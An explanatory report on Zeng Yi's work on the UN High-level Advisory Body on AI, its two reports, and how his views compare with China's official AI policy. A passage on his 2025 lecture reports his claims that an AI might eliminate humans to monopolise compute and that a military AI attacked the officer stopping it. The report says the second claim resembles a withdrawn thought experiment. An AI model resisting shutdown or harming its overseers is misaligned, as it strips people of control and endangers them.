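# Zeng Yi and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

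## The Advisory Body and Zeng Yi's place on it

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence ("the Advisory Body") was a group of 39 experts who spent a year working out how countries might govern AI together. Secretary-General António Guterres launched it on 26 October 2023. Its members wrote an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. Three days after the final report came out, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The compact committed them to a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on governing it, both of which the Advisory Body had recommended.

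Two of the 39 members came from China: Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor. Whether the reports reflect Zeng's ideas, and whether he spoke for the Chinese government, depends on how the UN picked the members and what they agreed to when they put their names to a text.

### Zeng before the appointment

Zeng (UN documents usually print the name as Yi Zeng, family name last) is a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation. He runs a laboratory there for brain-inspired AI and a research centre on AI ethics and governance, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2019 he led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, an early Chinese statement of ethics for AI, according to the encyclopedia article *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. BrainCog's *Advisory and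 Working Groups*, a list of his posts, has him joining a World Health Organization expert group on AI in health that year and, in 2020, the UNESCO expert group that helped prepare the agency's recommendation on AI ethics. It also lists him on China's national AI governance committee, under the Ministry of Science and Technology, from 2019. By 2023 he had therefore advised two UN agencies and his own government on AI ethics. That experience suits the body's brief and may be why he was chosen, but the UN gave no reasons for choosing any particular member.

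### From a 2020 proposal to 39 members

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. He saw three problems: developing countries were largely missing from the main forums on AI, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to bring them together, and public officials needed more expertise. To address them, he proposed a "multi-stakeholder" body, in which companies, academics and civil society groups sit alongside governments.

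In 2020, Guterres had institutions in mind as members of the body: states, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. By 2023 the seats belonged to individuals. The change matters for Zeng because, under the earlier plan, China could have held a seat as a state, and whoever filled it would have spoken for the government.

Setting up the board took three years. On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI, and the UN Security Council record lists Zeng among the invited speakers. IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* reports that Guterres said at the meeting he would convene the board as a first step. The United Nations then published a public call for experts on its *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page. Nominations, including self-nominations, closed on 31 August. UN officials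 said they would judge nominees on "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute" and gave no further criteria.

Twenty-eight civil society organisations objected to the nomination process in a letter to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They argued that three weeks was too short to run joint nominations and that nobody outside the UN knew what "suitability" meant. They asked the UN to allow six more weeks, share the selection criteria, and publish the nominations afterwards.

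Under the terms of reference, Guterres chose members from two pools, nominations by member states and names from the public call. The UN's membership lists give each person's post, and usually a country, but no nominator. They therefore do not show whether Beijing nominated Zeng, a colleague did, or he applied himself. Those routes would suggest rather different relationships with the Chinese government.

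The UN has also published two different figures for the size of the candidate pool. *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports "over 2,000 nominations". The slides for the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* presentation, a draft covering October 2023 to October 2024, report more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both could be right if some people received more than one nomination, but the UN has not explained the difference. On either figure, roughly one candidate in fifty got a seat.

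The number of seats also increased. An earlier United Nations page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a plan for "up to 32 experts". The final terms of reference provided for 38 members plus a member secretary.

### Who sat on it

Academics were the largest group, but the membership was varied. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the list from launch day, includes the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and the head of South Korea's privacy regulator. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony each had a senior executive on the body. The campaigners included Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights group in Pakistan, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Another member was a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology.

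The members came from 33 countries, though the UN appears to have counted by nationality. James Manyika of Google is listed under Zimbabwe, Mira Murati of OpenAI under Albania and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft under New Zealand. The members' nationalities were considerably more varied than their employers. Guterres told reporters at Davos in January 2024 that half the members came from the global North and half from the South, and that women outnumbered men by one, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter*.

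The launch-day list has three members from the United States and two each from China, India and Japan. The Netherlands also has two if a dual national is counted. Both Chinese members, Zeng and Zhang, were professors. The body included no executives from Chinese AI companies and no Chinese ministers or full-time officials, although several other governments had a minister or official on it. But both Zeng and Zhang had ties to the state. Zeng had his committee seat, and Zhang, who works on the regulation of algorithms at the China University of Political Science and Law, served as an expert on a committee of China's industry and information technology ministry.

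### How the members worked

The terms of reference, reprinted in both reports, set two deadlines. The members had to give Guterres and the member states a high-level analysis of options for governing AI internationally by 31 December 2023, and a second report by 31 August 2024. The second report could go as far as detailed recommendations for a new international agency. The members met the first deadline but missed the second by about three weeks, publishing on 19 September.

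The members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect UN structures and the "prerogatives" of nations, regions and industry. Donors funded the work outside the regular UN budget, and a small secretariat in Gill's office supported it. Gill was also one of the 39 members, serving as member secretary.

In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres said the body's recommendations would feed into talks on the Global Digital Compact, due for the Summit of the Future in September 2024. He promised that the group would work independently and asked it to consult widely.

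Manyika and Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state, chaired the body together. Ian Bremmer, a political risk consultant, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, were co-rapporteurs. An executive committee had to include every stakeholder group. Below that, the members split into five working groups, which the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report, lists in an annex:

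- Opportunities and Enablers
- Risks and Challenges
- Interoperability
- Alignment with Norms and Values
- International Institutions

Ten themes cut across the groups, among them ethics, gender, open-source AI and the future of work.

Zeng's working group is not on the public record. The annex lists the groups but not their members, and his official biographies don't mention it. His research interests would suit the second or fourth group, but he might have sat in neither.

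The first meeting took place online on 27 October 2023, the day after the launch. The members then met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, in Geneva from 11 to 13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. They did most of the work between these meetings. According to the slides, the working groups held more than 40 meetings over the year. Manyika told the reporters at Davos that "by one count" the members had held 400 meetings among themselves in just over two months, a figure that presumably included every call.

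At the same event, a Financial Times reporter asked what the members had disagreed about. Manyika described three arguments. Members from the global South, unlike those from the North, tended to be optimistic about AI and worried about being left out of it. Some members wanted to start with long-term risks and others with present ones, but he said this dispute did not last long. The third argument was over how soon to propose a particular institution. Schaake said some members had wanted to "put a marker down now" in case nobody took notice of the report, while she had thought it presumptuous to announce a design after six weeks. Zeng was not among the members at Davos, and neither speaker said whether he had taken a side.

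The Advisory Body held consultations through much of 2024. By its own estimate, more than 2,000 experts and other participants took part, and it received over 250 written submissions. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), lists 19 "deep dive" sessions between late March and late May on subjects from agriculture to faith, including three on peace and security. Staff from Gill's office visited China from 9 to 12 April, and the consultations also included a UN University conference in Macau later that month.

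The members also asked Gill's office to survey experts on AI risk. Between 13 and 25 May, 348 people from 68 countries replied, including 14 Chinese nationals and 72 Americans. The office drew its invitation list from its own contacts and the members' networks, then added referrals to reach under-represented regions. The sample therefore leaned towards people already close to the process, and 14 replies are too few to show much about Chinese expert opinion.

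### Whose views the reports express

Members served in their "personal capacity", speaking for themselves and not for a government or an employer. Both reports carry a notice that the wording implies no endorsement by the members' organisations. Murati's name in the final report did not commit OpenAI to anything, and Zeng's did not commit the Chinese Academy of Sciences, let alone the Chinese government.

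The second rule is that each report represents a "majority consensus". The phrase is odd because consensus at the UN normally means that nobody objects. According to the notice, "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". ("Unilateral" looks like a slip for "unanimous".) Sentences could therefore stay in a report over the objections of a minority, and outsiders cannot tell which ones did, because the members did not sign individual passages.

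Zeng's membership does not show what he thought of any particular passage in the final report. For example, the members suggest in the report that uncontrollable AI systems might one day justify a stronger international institution. Zeng lists AI safety among his interests, but he may have drafted that line, backed it, thought it too weak, or argued against it and lost. Crediting him with a passage requires separate evidence, such as a speech, an article or a statement that he signed. Even a close match between a speech of his and a paragraph of the report would show only that he agreed with it, because the body had 38 other members and thousands more people had sent in ideas.

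The personal-capacity rule clarifies whom the text binds, but any minister on the body remained a minister, and Zeng kept his seat on the national governance committee. Some members may not have sharply separated their personal and national roles either. Formally, neither Zeng nor Zhang represented China, but *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), an interview published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times two weeks after the launch, says that Zhang felt honoured "to represent China" on the body. The words are the reporter's paraphrase, so Zhang may have put it differently.

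### After the twelve months

The Advisory Body's one-year mandate ended in late October 2024. The terms of reference allowed Guterres to extend it, but there is no public announcement that he did. The UN describes the body in the past tense and says it lasted 12 months.

Several biographies still present Zeng's place on the body as current. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a Singapore government profile from April, introduces him as an expert of the body. CGTN's *Expert* (2025), an October report by China's state broadcaster, calls him a member, as do two undated profiles, Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* and UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*. Although UNIDIR is the UN's own disarmament research institute, its profile is more likely an old biography that nobody updated than evidence of an extension. Zeng's own list of posts gives end dates for some roles but no dates for this one.

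Zeng also has a separate UN post as a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR. He was a former member of the Advisory Body when he told CGTN in October 2025 that no single platform could solve every problem in AI governance, as the body's term had ended a year earlier.

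## What the interim and final reports proposed

Both reports start from the same problem, which the members called a "global governance deficit". AI systems cross borders easily, but most rules on them apply only within national borders, and many countries have had no say in writing those rules. In the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body also stressed that a small number of companies, in an even smaller number of countries, develop the technology and collect most of the rewards. In the final report, the members divided the deficit into gaps in representation (who takes part), coordination (whether the various efforts fit together) and implementation (whether anyone acts on them).

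### Who has joined what

To show the representation gap, the UN AI Advisory Body counted how many of seven non-UN international AI initiatives each UN member state had joined. Seven countries had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 of the 193 member states had joined none, including 48 in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. Every country in the UN's Western group had joined at least one.

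The seven countries at the top are the members of the G7, and no other country could have scored seven out of seven because one of the initiatives in the sample is a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 countries with a score of zero is more robust, but it also depends on what the advisory body left out. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, and if the body had counted it, no country would have scored zero.

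China's own score helps to show what the count measures.

| Initiative | Did China join? |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | No |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | Yes |
| Drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024) | No |
| Global Partnership on AI, ministerial declaration (2022) | No |
| G7 ministers' statement on AI (2023) | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes |
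| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | No |

China took part in two of the seven initiatives. It belongs to the G20, whose leaders endorsed its AI principles in June 2019, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists it among the countries represented. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories of the follow-up statement in Seoul. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had 46 adherents to its principles by December 2023 (38 members and eight others), according to the OECD (2024), and China was not one of them. China is also not a member of the G7 or the Global Partnership on AI, and it took no part in the Council of Europe's drafting.

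Twenty-three countries scored two. Yet China comes second, behind the United States, in the ranking of national AI capacity that the members used elsewhere in the final report. It also had national rules for AI services, which the members had examined for the interim report. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much AI a country builds or whether it regulates AI. It measures formal membership of particular groupings, most of which Western governments and their allies set up. It is a rough measure even of that, because the G20 based its principles on the OECD's, and China gets a "yes" for one and a "no" for the other. The count is good evidence that most African governments were absent from these initiatives, but not that China was isolated from AI governance.

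### Five principles and seven functions

The members proposed no institutions in the interim report. They set out five principles for whoever might design one:

1. Govern AI inclusively, for the benefit of all. Every country, large or small, should be able to take part.
2. Govern it in the public interest. Companies cannot simply regulate themselves, and states need to enforce binding norms.
3. Develop the rules for AI together with rules for data, and promote "data commons", pools of data that many people can use.
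4. Seek support from all countries, and work through a network of new and existing institutions that includes companies, academics and civil society.
5. Base the whole effort on the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

The members then listed seven functions that somebody would have to perform at the international level. They ranked these by "institutional hardness", from only informing governments at the soft end to checking whether they comply with binding rules at the hard end. The interim report also breaks the functions into 15 smaller tasks and estimates how long each would take to set up.

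| Function, from soft to hard | Examples | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Assess where AI is heading | Regular expert reports, early warnings of risks | 6–12 months |
| Make different countries' rules compatible | A global framework endorsed at the UN | 6–24 months |
| Harmonise standards and safety frameworks | Links between national AI safety institutes | 12–24 months |
| Help countries develop and use AI | Legal liability rules, testing across borders | 12–24 months |
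| Share talent, data and computing power | Joint research and development | 12–24 months |
| Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Incident reports, enforcement schemes, off-switches | Over 36 months |
| Secure compliance with norms | Negotiating norms, then verifying compliance | 24–36 months for norms, over 36 for verification |

The order makes practical sense because scientists can write an assessment without permission to inspect a laboratory, whereas verification requires governments to agree on rules and let outsiders check compliance. It also meant a long wait for enforcement, verification and an emergency response, which would not have been in place before December 2026 even if governments had started work the day the interim report came out.

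The members called this approach "form follows function", meaning that they would settle the functions first and choose the institutions later. Under the fourth principle, however, they wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure", which seems to mean something more than a series of meetings.

### From functions to recommendations

Most respondents in the 2024 consultations supported the functions. They asked for more on data governance, which the members had made a principle but not a separate function. They were much less supportive of the hard functions. According to the members' summary, respondents said that countries would need treaty obligations before any institution could monitor or enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for such an institution.

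The seven recommendations in the final report follow that advice fairly closely. Two propose a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which would cover the assessment of AI and much of the work on compatible rules. The other five deal with standards, capacity-building, funding, data and the UN's own organisation. None of the seven creates a body for monitoring, verification or enforcement. The closest provision is for governments to voluntarily tell one another about serious AI incidents through the dialogue. On publication day, Guterres backed all seven recommendations in a video message, which the UN released as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*.

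**An AI standards exchange.** The main international standards bodies had published three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. The members complained that these had no common language. Engineers and social scientists use words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" in different senses, and many standards written for narrow technical purposes have little connection with the ethical values that other standards are meant to protect. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and point out what was missing. It would bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel, but the UN would not write standards itself.

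The members proposed a **capacity development network** to help countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. It would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would train officials, run online courses and fellowships, and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to data and computing power. China had sponsored a General Assembly resolution on this kind of help, known as capacity-building, that summer.

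As evidence of need, the members wrote that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country. They acknowledged in a footnote that their list was only a proxy, since most of the machines on it lack the chips for advanced AI. The claim also can be true only if China, which has long had machines high on such lists, does not count as a developing country, though its government says it is one.

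The members proposed a **global fund for AI** to help countries that could not otherwise afford the basics, and so "put a floor under the AI divide". They estimated that this would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated computing time and other in-kind help. That is less than 1 per cent of what private investors put into AI in 2023. They had in mind smaller models, such as one for training farmers in their own language, and data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build. The fund would be too small for competing at the frontier. The members mention a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, and the lower estimate would cover five of those.

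Raising the money looks like the hard part. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, an existing fund that the members examined, took in $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of their lower estimate. Companies had given it $83,155 since 2017.

**A global AI data framework.** In response to requests for more on data, the members recommended a framework that would set out shared definitions and principles for training data, standards for recording where the data came from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. They suggested that a body such as the UN's commission on trade law could start the process. They also favoured data trusts, in which people or organisations pool their data and trustees grant access on terms set by the owners, who keep their legal rights. For instance, a hospital group could let researchers train a diagnostic model on its records without allowing any other use of them. The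 framework would create no new data rights, and its results would not have to be legally binding.

The advisory body proposed **an AI office in the UN Secretariat** that would report to the Secretary-General and act as the "glue" between the other six proposals. The members counted 29 documents on AI that UN and related organisations had produced in their own fields, from health to policing. None was binding, and they followed no overall strategy. The office would coordinate this work, advise the Secretary-General and support the panel and the dialogue, with some of its staff on loan from other UN agencies. An early task would be to help governments compare the levels of risk at which their safety rules apply.

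### Why the members did not propose an agency

The members considered proposing the international agency that their terms of reference allowed for, but decided against it, "currently".

Their first reason was political. They found that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and they wanted to propose things the UN could realistically do within a year. They also accepted the view from the consultations that no one had yet made a convincing case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement.

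The members then considered the existing agencies most often suggested as models and found that each fitted AI badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on a bargain in which countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in return for guarantees against making weapons. Inspectors can police that bargain because nuclear energy depends on specific materials, which governments largely control, and because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide. The UN agencies for aviation and shipping deal with established technologies that already have national regulators. The civilian uses of those technologies are easy to separate from military ones, but general-purpose AI has no clear line between the two. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was a better model for sharing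 resources, but the members thought AI research needed to be spread over more places.

These comparisons are persuasive reasons not to copy an existing agency but weaker reasons not to have one at all, and the members did not use them to rule one out. They suggested that a future agency might set safety norms, monitor systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. These are mostly the hard functions from the interim report, which the members put off to a later date.

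The members said they would expect governments to reconsider if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They gave three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that somebody will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI systems are developing qualities that suggest "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024

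The thresholds are loose, because the members did not say how anyone would measure them or who would announce that a system had crossed one. They suggested a "watching brief" instead, in which the scientific panel could commission research on the question and governments could share incidents through the dialogue. Member states would decide whether to start formal talks. The members acknowledged that a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque. That is a good argument for building some capacity to monitor AI before it is needed, but the plan relies on what governments and companies choose to share.

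### Criticisms and the members' answers

The law professor David Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, found the five principles "somewhat abstract for actual governance". His best example was the principle on data. The members wanted both to protect privacy and to make more data available for AI, but they did not explain which should take priority when the two conflict, or who should decide. Kaye was also surprised that they never mentioned the UN's human rights office. They did not discuss competition law, the usual tool against concentrated power, even though they had named such power as the central problem.

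The members kept the wording of the principles almost unchanged in the final report but responded on the details. Data trusts let the owners of data decide how others may use it. This partly answers the question of who decides, but does not settle what happens when one country's law permits a use that another's forbids. The members said that the data framework would not prescribe how existing rights apply internationally. They wrote that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance, and gave the human rights office a part in the work on standards and in staffing the AI office, a smaller role than the central one Kaye had wanted. On competition, they mostly deferred to national and regional authorities but suggested workshops on antitrust law alongside the dialogue.

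Kaye had also asked why countries should make their rules compatible if the main beneficiaries would be multinational companies. The members replied that inconsistent standards also raise costs for small businesses in developing countries, and that without common rules, governments may compete for investment by weakening protections. The second reason is stronger because it would apply even if no company saved money.

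Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), published eleven days after the final report, mainly criticizes the changes between the two reports. The digital rights group argued that the members had abandoned "form follows function" and were filling gaps in a patchwork one at a time. It saw less emphasis on bringing countries' rules into line with human rights standards. It also wanted the UN to establish risk monitoring and common standards before helping more countries gain access to AI. Finally, it worried that outside groups would find a single office, probably in New York, harder to influence than the existing spread of UN agencies and forums.

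The final report answers the point about the office. The members proposed that the office work through other agencies and lead a steering committee jointly with several of them. The report does not really answer the point about the order of work. The members proposed to pursue access, standards and scientific assessment together, and they replaced the interim timetable with little more than a list of first-year tasks for the office. They still said that functions should come before institutions, but the report does not make clear when, or whether, anyone would take up the harder functions.

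The most serious criticism is weak enforcement. Some organisations the members consulted asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth". The members complained in the final report that compliance with AI norms "rests on voluntarism", but then recommended voluntary incident reports, optional model contracts and a non-binding standards register. Their main defence was that treaties have to come first. That is reasonable, because inspectors need rules to inspect against, but none of the seven recommendations would start negotiations on a general AI treaty.

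The Advisory Body's members also defended their proposals by arguing that institutions can be effective without a treaty. In the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, members review one another, and countries that fall short lose reputation. The task force works because of that review, but the Advisory Body's members did not recommend one for AI, even though their December 2023 list of functions had included "reporting and peer review". They were firmer about weapons, writing that AI should not automate decisions to kill and urging governments to act on Guterres's call to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

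## What Zeng argued and how it compares with China's official position

Zeng made his public case for governing AI in a Security Council briefing, a conference speech, a university lecture and a few interviews, mostly with Chinese state media. He doesn't name either of the Advisory Body's reports, the scientific panel or the governance dialogue in his main English statements, and searches in Chinese turn up no remark in which he does. His opinion of those proposals is therefore unknown, though what he wanted from international governance in general is clearer.

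### Extinction risk at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023, three months before his appointment, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He introduced his remarks as "my personal view", according to the official record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

Zeng argued that the AI systems of the day were information-processing tools with no real understanding, so people could not trust them to make decisions. He drew several rules from this. AI should not make life-and-death decisions. It should not negotiate between countries either, because it might exploit human weaknesses such as distrust. Chatbots should not write "I think", because there is no "I" in the model. People must have effective control of every AI-enabled weapon, which means not giving operators more information than they can handle. Humans should also make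 every final decision on the use of nuclear weapons.

Zeng then told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, nobody had found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and a system that did so would not know what death was. In the long term, people had given superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades.

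The long-term argument is common among AI safety researchers. The near-term argument is incomplete, because manipulation could plausibly start a war, but Zeng did not explain how it would kill everyone. He suggested a different mechanism when he took questions after a lecture at Peking University in November 2025. According to Yenching Academy's published summary, *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), he said an AI told to finish a computation at any cost might eliminate humans to monopolise computing resources. He also described, as a true case, a military AI that tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. He gave no source, and the case closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then withdrew, saying it was a thought experiment. The case illustrates how a badly specified goal could turn lethal, but it is poor evidence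 that this has happened.

### Can experts agree where governments can't?

Zeng did not expect the Council to solve any of this quickly. He suggested that it consider a working group on AI for peace and security. He said experts would find it "easier to reach a consensus from a scientific and technical point of view" and could then help Council members decide.

That is plausible for some questions. Engineers from rival countries could test whether an overloaded operator still notices a wrong target, and should get the same answer whoever employs them. It is less plausible for arms control, where governments disagree mainly about whether to give up an advantage and whether their rivals would cheat. Experts also disagree with each other, as the Advisory Body's members did over long-term risks. Zeng said in the 2025 lecture that he had once looked for a definition of AI and found more than 70,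 some of them contradictory.

His answer may be that researchers have to behave differently from diplomats. He helped to issue AIR Net's *研究者在人工智能发展与治理中的角色与职责* (2025), a joint statement on the role of researchers in AI governance. In it, the new research network asks researchers to be neutral, responsible and far-sighted, and to take part in policymaking. But many AI researchers, including Zeng, work for companies or state institutes with a stake in the outcome.

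The Chinese delegation gave the working group little support. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, thanked Zeng for his briefing but suggested only that the Council could study how AI affects conflicts. Brazil's representative thought the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was a better place for a long-term discussion.

Zeng gave a stronger reason for cooperation in a CGTN interview that the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) reposted in March 2024. He said that countries need to talk to those they disagree with because they cannot otherwise know how the other side is handling safety, and another country's unsafe AI "will create problems for you". This argument requires only that governments want to avoid the consequences of one another's accidents, so it does not depend on neutral experts or shared values. He made a similar point that September, saying that each country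 faces risks it cannot fully anticipate. The World Internet Conference published the remark as *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024).

### Safety as part of capacity-building

The September remark came from a speech Zeng gave at a seminar in Beijing. His research centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, published the speech as *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*. The centre dates the seminar to 13 September 2024, but the conference's notice gives 3 September and came out on the 6th, so the earlier date must be right. Zeng therefore spoke about two weeks before the Advisory Body published its final report.

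Zeng argued that governments and developers mostly react to AI risks after they appear, and that they should study in advance how models work and how they might fail. He called safety and governance "core components" of capacity-building, along with infrastructure, research, industrial uses and public literacy. He reasoned that countries with advanced AI are the first to encounter both its benefits and its dangers. He cited data showing that these countries have more AI incidents, though this may partly be because they use more AI and report on it more.

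Including safety in capacity-building has a political advantage. Governments that worry about being left out of AI may resist safety rules that look like a condition of entry, but they have less reason to refuse help testing the systems they buy. However, training regulators in countries with little AI of their own would not do much to restrain the most advanced developers, who would be the main source of the existential risks Zeng worries about.

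Zeng called for a global framework "with the United Nations as the main channel", under which countries would deal with current risks and prepare for "potential catastrophic or existential risks". He said existing arrangements suffered from "small yard and high fence", US officials' phrase for strict export controls on a narrow range of technologies. He also criticised "large yard with small gate", which he did not explain but which presumably means a broad grouping that few countries can enter.

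### A "main channel" but not the only platform

By October 2025 Zeng was putting more weight on the UN's limits. He told CGTN that no one platform could solve every problem, and mentioned the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization as groups that handle their own challenges. The UN's role, he said, was to "inspire different mechanisms" to contribute. In his lecture the next month, he called the UN the only legitimate institution in which all countries have equitable representation, but acknowledged that it was inefficient and had limited resources. He said it should coordinate other efforts, not replace them.

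This fits with the "main channel" if the phrase means a place where separate efforts come together. Two Fudan University scholars, Jiang and Jiang (2026), interpret it in roughly that way in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, a paper on the UN as the main channel. They write in a footnote that a main channel brings scattered mechanisms together and aligns their norms, without exclusive control. They give it less power to compel than a leader but a broader role than a coordinator. They were writing after Zeng's speech, so their definition doesn't show what he meant. But he had called for a global mechanism to coordinate regional networks in March 2024, six months before the speech, so he probably had coordination in mind throughout.

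It is less clear what a coordinator can do when countries refuse to cooperate. In the November lecture, Zeng warned that global AI governance was "at risk of failure" and said he preferred agreement on specific solutions to a single model of governance. He gave the example of technical standards that let different privacy systems work together. Countries can adopt such standards without agreeing on why privacy matters, and each gains by joining. Dangerous AI is a different problem because a country or company that stays outside an agreement may gain an advantage and still put everyone at risk.

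He also favoured "data sovereignty", meaning that countries should store data for AI systems within their own borders. He said that about 90 per cent of the content in language models is in English, so the models cannot represent local values. Storing data at home would not correct that by itself, because a country would still need the computing power and skills to use it. Zeng wanted developed countries to help with both, under the UN framework.

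Three days after the lecture, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, presented a report on AI safety that they had led for the World Internet Conference. According to China Daily's (2025) summary, the report calls for a UN-centred system with "authoritative and efficient governance" and stronger compliance review. Such a system would need more authority than coordination usually involves. Because the report was a joint work, its stronger wording may not reflect Zeng's own preference.

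### How the official texts compare

The Chinese government published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about a week before the launch of the Advisory Body. The UN received the full text with Zhang Jun's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). China later led resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. Because China needed other countries' support, the resolution reflects what they would accept and may leave out things China wanted.

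The table also includes Zhang Linghan, the other Chinese member of the Advisory Body, who spoke to the Global Times in November 2023.

| Subject | Zeng, 2023–2025 | Initiative, 2023 | Resolution 78/311, 2024 | Zhang Linghan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UN | "Main channel" that coordinates others | Place to discuss a new international institution | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation | Framework most likely to build consensus |
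| Developing countries | Help with data, skills and safety | Equal rights and a stronger voice | Training, finance and technology transfer | General support for sharing benefits |
| Exclusion | Against "small yard and high fence" | Against exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | For a non-discriminatory business environment | Expected US chip controls to backfire |
| Human control | Over all AI-enabled weapons and nuclear decisions | Over AI in general | Military uses left out | Not discussed |
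| Extinction | A near-term and long-term risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Zeng agreed with China's official position on the UN and on developing countries, but this is weak evidence of whose views he was voicing, because others held similar positions. Guterres wanted the same things, and Brazil's representative told the Council in 2023 that only the UN could coordinate AI governance globally.

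Opposition to exclusion is more distinctive, because the Chinese government uses it to criticise US technology controls. At the July 2023 meeting, Zhang Jun accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". Zeng criticised no country that day and asked only that the UN leave no one behind. He came closer to the official complaint in September 2024, when he referred to the "high fence".

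Zeng went well beyond the official texts on extinction. He also signed two open letters in 2023, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, a US research institute that campaigns on AI risk. One letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the other, the Statement on AI Risk, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Both came out before the UN appointed him. The pause letter is in tension with the Initiative, in which the government insists on every country's equal right to develop AI. But signing it did not go much against China's national interest, since a pause in early 2023 would have mainly affected American companies.

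Zeng's view of humanity's place in the world is even further from the official one. In the Initiative, the government calls for a "people-centered approach". Zeng told the Security Council that people might have to change how they treat other species if they wanted a superintelligence to protect them. In a 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. He used the ant comparison again in his 2025 lecture, asking whether people who fear a powerful AI have ever thought of protecting creatures weaker than themselves. None of the three official or semi-official texts in the table contains anything like this.

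In the Initiative, the government went further than Zeng by supporting discussions on an international institution to govern AI. Zeng proposed a working group and a UN framework in 2023. Zhang Linghan was more cautious than either, saying it was too early to discuss what kind of regulator countries could build.

The official position has also moved towards Zeng's. In November 2024, 16 months after Zeng's briefing, Xi Jinping agreed with US President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk "more concretely" about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. The two positions still differ, though. MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements from China, and the government statements it quotes mention losing control of AI but not extinction.

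### Whose viewpoint was it?

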